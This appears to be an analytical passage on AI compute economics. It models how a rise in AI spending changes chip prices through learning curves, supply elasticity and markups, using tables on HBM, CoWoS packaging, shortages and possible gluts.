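The two methods must give the same total, so comparing them can reveal hidden assumptions in either. For example, if chip production grows 30% a year after the boom and chip efficiency grows 20%, compute grows 56%. If spending grows only 10% a year, price-performance must improve by 42% a year. Better chips provide 20 percentage points of this, and the rest requires the price of a chip to fall by about 15% a year, through lower margins or cheaper manufacturing. A forecaster who expects neither has to lower the forecast for chip production or raise the one for spending.

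Neither growth factor in the AI 2027 calculation depends on cumulative production, so the forecaster has to build any learning into the assumed trends. The calculation also doesn't model how higher prices increase production. Treating supply as fixed is therefore most reasonable over a short period, before new fabs can open.

AI 2027's forecast of 2.25-fold growth a year was well below the 3.3-fold average that Epoch AI measured from 2022. Over three years, the lower rate gives an 11-fold increase and the higher one a 36-fold increase. But growth may since have slowed to about the forecast rate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts current growth at about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold historically, and projects a fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown to supply bottlenecks, mainly in the most advanced lithography machines, and says this is in line with forthcoming work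 by the AI Futures Project.

A slowdown like that would make prices much more sensitive to spending. If spending on new chips grew 1.5-fold in a year and the compute they provided grew 1.25-fold, the price of compute would rise by 20%. Under Cotra's trend, it would fall by 24% in the same year. The difference comes entirely from whether the forecaster treats price or supply as given.

The table compares what each model implies when AI spending rises.

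| Model | What determines the price of compute | Effect of higher spending on the price | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Time | None | Any effect of spending on the price |
| Davidson (2023) | Cumulative hardware research | Falls if the money goes to research | Shortages caused by higher demand |
| GATE (2025) | Hardware research and the speed of expansion | Rises temporarily if the money buys chips; falls slowly if it pays for research | Markups and shortages of single components |
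| AI 2027 (2025) | Spending divided by the supply of compute (implied) | Rises | Extra production in response to higher prices |

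## How much would a doubling of AI spending change the price of compute?

If AI spending suddenly doubled, the price of compute would be roughly 60% higher in the first year than without the doubling. By the fifth year, after new fabs had opened, it might be about 5% lower. Both figures come from a simple illustrative model that combines learning, slow supply and markups. The long-run saving depends mainly on whose production counts as experience, how much of that experience carries over to new chips, and whether sellers change their markups.

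### A model with learning and time

The model has two equations:

price = markup × cost

cost = constant × e^(−at) × X^(−b)

X is the total amount of AI compute ever made, and b is the exponent in Wright's law. Cost also falls at a continuous rate a for reasons unrelated to production, such as discoveries elsewhere. None of the published forecasting models includes an experience curve, so this model can only illustrate how the effects combine.

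Suppose the markup stays the same and spending grows at a continuous rate s. The compute that buyers get grows because they spend more and because each dollar buys more:

growth of compute = s + a + b × (growth of X)

Lafond and colleagues show that when output grows steadily, cumulative output grows at the same rate. The growth of X is then the same as the growth of compute, and solving for it gives

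growth of compute = (s + a) / (1 − b)

If spending doubles every year, s is 0.693. With a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.322. If nothing else lowers the cost (a = 0), the growth rate is 0.693 / 0.678 = 1.02, so compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. Spending only doubles, so the price must fall by about 28% a year.

The fall is larger than 20% because lower costs also increase output. Doubling output lowers the cost by 20%, which lets the same money buy 25% more compute. Producing that extra compute lowers the cost again, and the cycle repeats with smaller and smaller reductions until the total fall reaches 28%. A single, lasting doubling of spending would also eventually leave the price 28% below its previous path. This would take many years, because at first much of the cumulative output would date from before the doubling.

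The formula works only if b is below 1, which means a learning rate below 50%, and it gives implausible results well before that limit. With the exponent of 0.85 from the long-run transistor curve, doubling spending every year would make compute grow about 100-fold a year. This is another reason not to attribute the whole transistor curve to production.

The boom provides a rough test of the learning rate. From early 2023 to late 2025, spending on AI chips grew about 2.7-fold a year and performance per dollar grew 49% a year. If learning caused all of that improvement, the formula implies a learning rate of 18%. If the price would have fallen by 25% a year anyway, as it did before the boom, the implied rate is only 5%. A 25% independent fall combined with a 20% learning rate would have reduced prices by 59% a year, but they fell by 33%. Scarcity or higher markups could have kept prices up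 despite learning, so the test doesn't rule out a higher rate.

### Whose experience counts?

The formula assumes that AI chips have their own experience curve. If they share one with phones and computers, a doubling of AI spending raises cumulative production by a much smaller percentage.

Suppose the industry has made 100 units of a product and makes 15 a year, 3 of them for AI. After another year, cumulative output would normally be 115. If AI buyers take 6 units instead of 3 and everyone else buys as many as before, the total reaches 118. With a learning rate of 20%, the extra units lower the cost per unit by only about 0.8%.

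Suppose that only AI production provides useful experience, and that 5 of the first 100 units were for AI. After a year, the same doubling brings AI's cumulative output to 11 units instead of 8, which lowers the cost by about 10%. The table also shows the effect after ten years if yearly output stays at these levels.

| Experience that counts | Saving after one year | Saving after ten years |
|---|---|---|
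| All output | 0.8% | 4% |
| Only output for AI | 10% | 18% |

The same effect appears in *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the electricity industry, where a given amount of extra sales lowers the cost of a new technology more than that of a mature one.

When fabs are full, extra AI orders may add no experience. If AI companies outbid phone makers for 3 units, AI gets 6 units instead of 3, but total output still reaches only 115. The process improves no faster than it would have without the extra orders, unless engineers learn something from making large AI dies that they would not learn from making phone chips.

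### AI's share of each component

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component goes to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The packaging figure is for CoWoS, the TSMC method that nearly all leading AI chips use.

| Component | Share of 2025 supply used by the four designers | Share of their component spending in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
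| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | about 90% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 15% |
| 3 to 5 nm processor wafers | 10 to 12% | 13% |

Processor wafers fit the shared curve. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used about 180,000 advanced wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025, while world output was about 2.5 million and 3.8 million. The extra 200,000 wafers raised the two-year total by about 3%. At a learning rate of 20%, that would reduce the cost of a wafer by 1%, or less if earlier production is included.

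However, AI's share of the newest wafers is growing quickly. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures cover a single node and may count more kinds of AI chip, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. They still suggest that AI chips will soon account for most of the new manufacturing experience at 3 nm. But part of the increase comes from wafers that phone makers no longer buy, so it adds nothing to total output.

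Packaging is much closer to having its own experience curve. Epoch AI's capacity estimates imply about 310,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, 645,000 in 2025 and just over a million in 2026. TSMC would therefore package more wafers in 2026 than in the previous two years combined. At the usual learning rate, doubling cumulative output would lower the cost by 20%, but higher yields can't provide much of that saving. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older version of CoWoS at 95 to 99%. The version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips started with a lower yield, but a change to the masks had fixed the main problem by late 2024. Most further savings would have to come from a faster or cheaper packaging process.

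HBM falls between the two cases. The four designers used about 66% of it in 2024, but Chinese companies were buying much of the rest before American export controls took effect, so AI's share of demand was higher. Manufacturers' experience of stacking memory therefore comes almost entirely from AI orders. But the memory cells inside each die are similar to those in ordinary DRAM, which manufacturers have been making for decades.

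Weighting the two cases by component spending gives a rough estimate for the whole chip. If all of HBM's cost follows AI's own curve, doubling AI output for a year lowers the cost of components by about 8%. If half of HBM's cost follows the shared curve instead, the saving is about 5%. Either way, most of the saving comes from memory and packaging, and almost none from processor wafers.

These estimates assume that twice the money gets AI buyers twice as many units. If it gets them only 26% more, the saving on AI's own curve shrinks from 10% to 3%.

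### From shortage to a possible glut

To trace the price over several years, suppose AI chips have their own experience curve and the industry has made 200 units so far. It would normally make 100 a year, but spending doubles at the start of the first year and stays doubled. The supply elasticity is 0.5 in the first year, which matches the default values of *GATE*, then 1 in the second and 2 in the third. From the fourth year, new fabs can meet all demand at the normal markup. The table compares each year with the same year without the doubling.

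| Year | Compute bought | Cost reduction from experience | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +26% | 0% | +59% |
| 2 | +43% | 3% | +40% |
| 3 | +64% | 5% | +22% |
| 4 | +116% | 7% | −7% |
| 5 | +124% | 11% | −11% |

For the first three years, the shortage raises the price of compute more than experience lowers it. The shortage also delays the savings from experience, because fabs can't gain experience from chips they don't have the capacity to make.

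Other progress may partly hide the shortage's effect on prices. If the price would otherwise have fallen by 25% a year, buyers would see it rise by 19% in the first year and fall by 34% in the second. An analyst who looked only at the second year might conclude that the boom had made compute cheaper, although compute would still cost 40% more than it would have without the boom.

TSMC's situation in 2026 resembles the early years in the table. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports 3 nm capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter and planned price increases of up to 15%. Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025 works out to about 133,000 wafers a month, so supply had grown by roughly 20 to 31%. If a single rise in demand had caused both the growth in supply and the price increases, the supply elasticity would be at least 1.3. The short-run elasticity was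 probably lower, because TSMC had ordered much of the new equipment earlier and charges less than buyers would pay.

The extra capacity did not end the shortage. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that demand had "outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3 nm, 2 nm and packaging capacity were all still short in September, even as Amazon's chip unit obtained more 3 nm wafers.

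Supply could also take longer to catch up than assumed in the table. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to go from planning to deployment, and that uncertain returns will lead investors to expand in steps, waiting to see how each product sells. This caution would prolong the shortage but make a glut less likely.

A glut would follow if chipmakers overestimated how much capacity they needed. Suppose the fabs that open in the fourth year can make 25% more than buyers want at the normal markup. To sell it all, suppliers would have to lower the price to 26% below what it would have been without the doubling, although experience would have reduced their costs by only 7%. A supplier that normally charged twice its cost would then charge 1.6 times its cost. The low price would last only until demand grew or suppliers cut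 production.

Building in stages reduces this risk. Bain & Company's *Technology Report* estimates that the empty building for a leading-edge fab costs about $2 billion and takes more than two years to construct. The equipment costs up to $9 billion and takes up to 18 months to bring into full use. A company that has finished the building can therefore postpone most of the spending until demand rises, and then needs at most 18 months to reach full use.

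### A change in markup

Markups can change the price much faster than learning can. If a seller lowers its price from four times its production cost to three times, its gross margin falls from 75% to 67% and buyers pay 25% less. At a 20% learning rate, the industry would have to increase its cumulative output about 2.4-fold to get the same reduction.

The model also assumes that sellers cut prices by the same percentage as their costs fall. If Nvidia cut the price of a B200 only by the dollars it saved, the price would fall much less, because production accounts for about a fifth of that price.

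Some of the first-year price increase in the model is a higher markup caused by scarcity. The rest may come from higher production costs when suppliers expand quickly, such as overtime or less suitable equipment. The formula for supply elasticity doesn't separate the two. Buyers pay the same price in either case, but a higher markup can disappear as soon as demand weakens.

### Which assumptions matter most?

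The next table changes one assumption at a time. It adds a new generation of chips at the start of the fifth year, which keeps half the saving from earlier production. When the first-year supply elasticity changes, later elasticities change in proportion. Supply catches up in the fourth year in every case.

| Assumption | Price in year 1 | Price in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Central case: 20% learning, elasticity 0.5, half carry-over | +59% | −5% |
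| 10% learning rate | +59% | −2% |
| 30% learning rate | +59% | −9% |
| First-year supply elasticity of 0.25 | +74% | −4% |
| First-year supply elasticity of 2 | +26% | −7% |
| No carry-over | +59% | 0% |
| Full carry-over | +59% | −11% |
| Shared curve, with AI buying a fifth of normal output | +59% | −1% |
| Markup a quarter lower by year 5 | +59% | −29% |

Of these assumptions, only supply elasticity matters in the first year. By the fifth year, a plausible change in markup has a larger effect than any learning assumption. Carry-over matters slightly more than the learning rate over the ranges in the table, and sharing the curve removes most of the saving.

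The range for the learning rate could be wider. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), which applies Wright's law to investment, cites an older review in which most industries had rates between 5% and 40%. But most estimates for chipmakers are near 20%, so a much higher rate would need strong evidence from AI chips.

Evidence on carry-over is more divided. Most of Irwin and Klenow's results for memory support the row with no carry-over, while Siebert's estimate is close to the central case. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning between generations was "pervasive" in EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its data without power.

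With no carry-over, the saving disappears only when the new chip is launched. If spending stays doubled, fabs make more of the new chip than they otherwise would, so its cost falls faster. Carry-over therefore matters most in a temporary boom, which ends before higher output can lower the cost of the next generation.

The table's main omission is research. Chip revenue pays for new processes and designs, so doubling spending could raise the independent rate of progress, a. In *GATE*, doubling hardware research makes compute 19% cheaper after ten years, a larger saving than most in the table. The effect within five years would be smaller, and it depends on companies spending the extra revenue on research instead of keeping it as profit.

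### When spending stops growing

Spending can't keep doubling for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that large cloud companies' capital spending is growing about 70% a year and that total AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. It also estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If the whole industry had to match that growth while chips delivered 30% more computing power per dollar each year regardless of spending, buyers would need to triple their spending every year. With a 20% learning rate as well, they would need to double it every year, which would still take spending from $1 trillion to $8 trillion in three years.

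If spending stops growing after a long period of steady growth, experience keeps accumulating but lowers the price more slowly. With no other progress and a constant markup, the price t years later is

price = starting price × (1 + s × t)^(−b / (1 − b))

Here s is the old growth rate of spending. For a 20% learning rate and spending that used to double every year, the formula gives these yearly falls:

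| Year after spending stops growing | Fall in price that year |
|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 28% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 4% |

The total amount of compute ever made would still more than double in the first year after the halt. Epoch AI likewise expects that the stock of working compute could keep growing for years if spending stayed flat.

Buyers may not notice at first that production costs are falling more slowly. If spending stops growing while fabs ordered during the boom are still opening, scarcity ends and markups shrink, so the price of compute could fall faster than it did during the boom.

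Bain & Company reports that chip downturns rarely last more than two years, because growing demand soon uses up the spare capacity. If AI spending stayed flat instead, low prices could last until chipmakers closed old production lines or moved them to other products.
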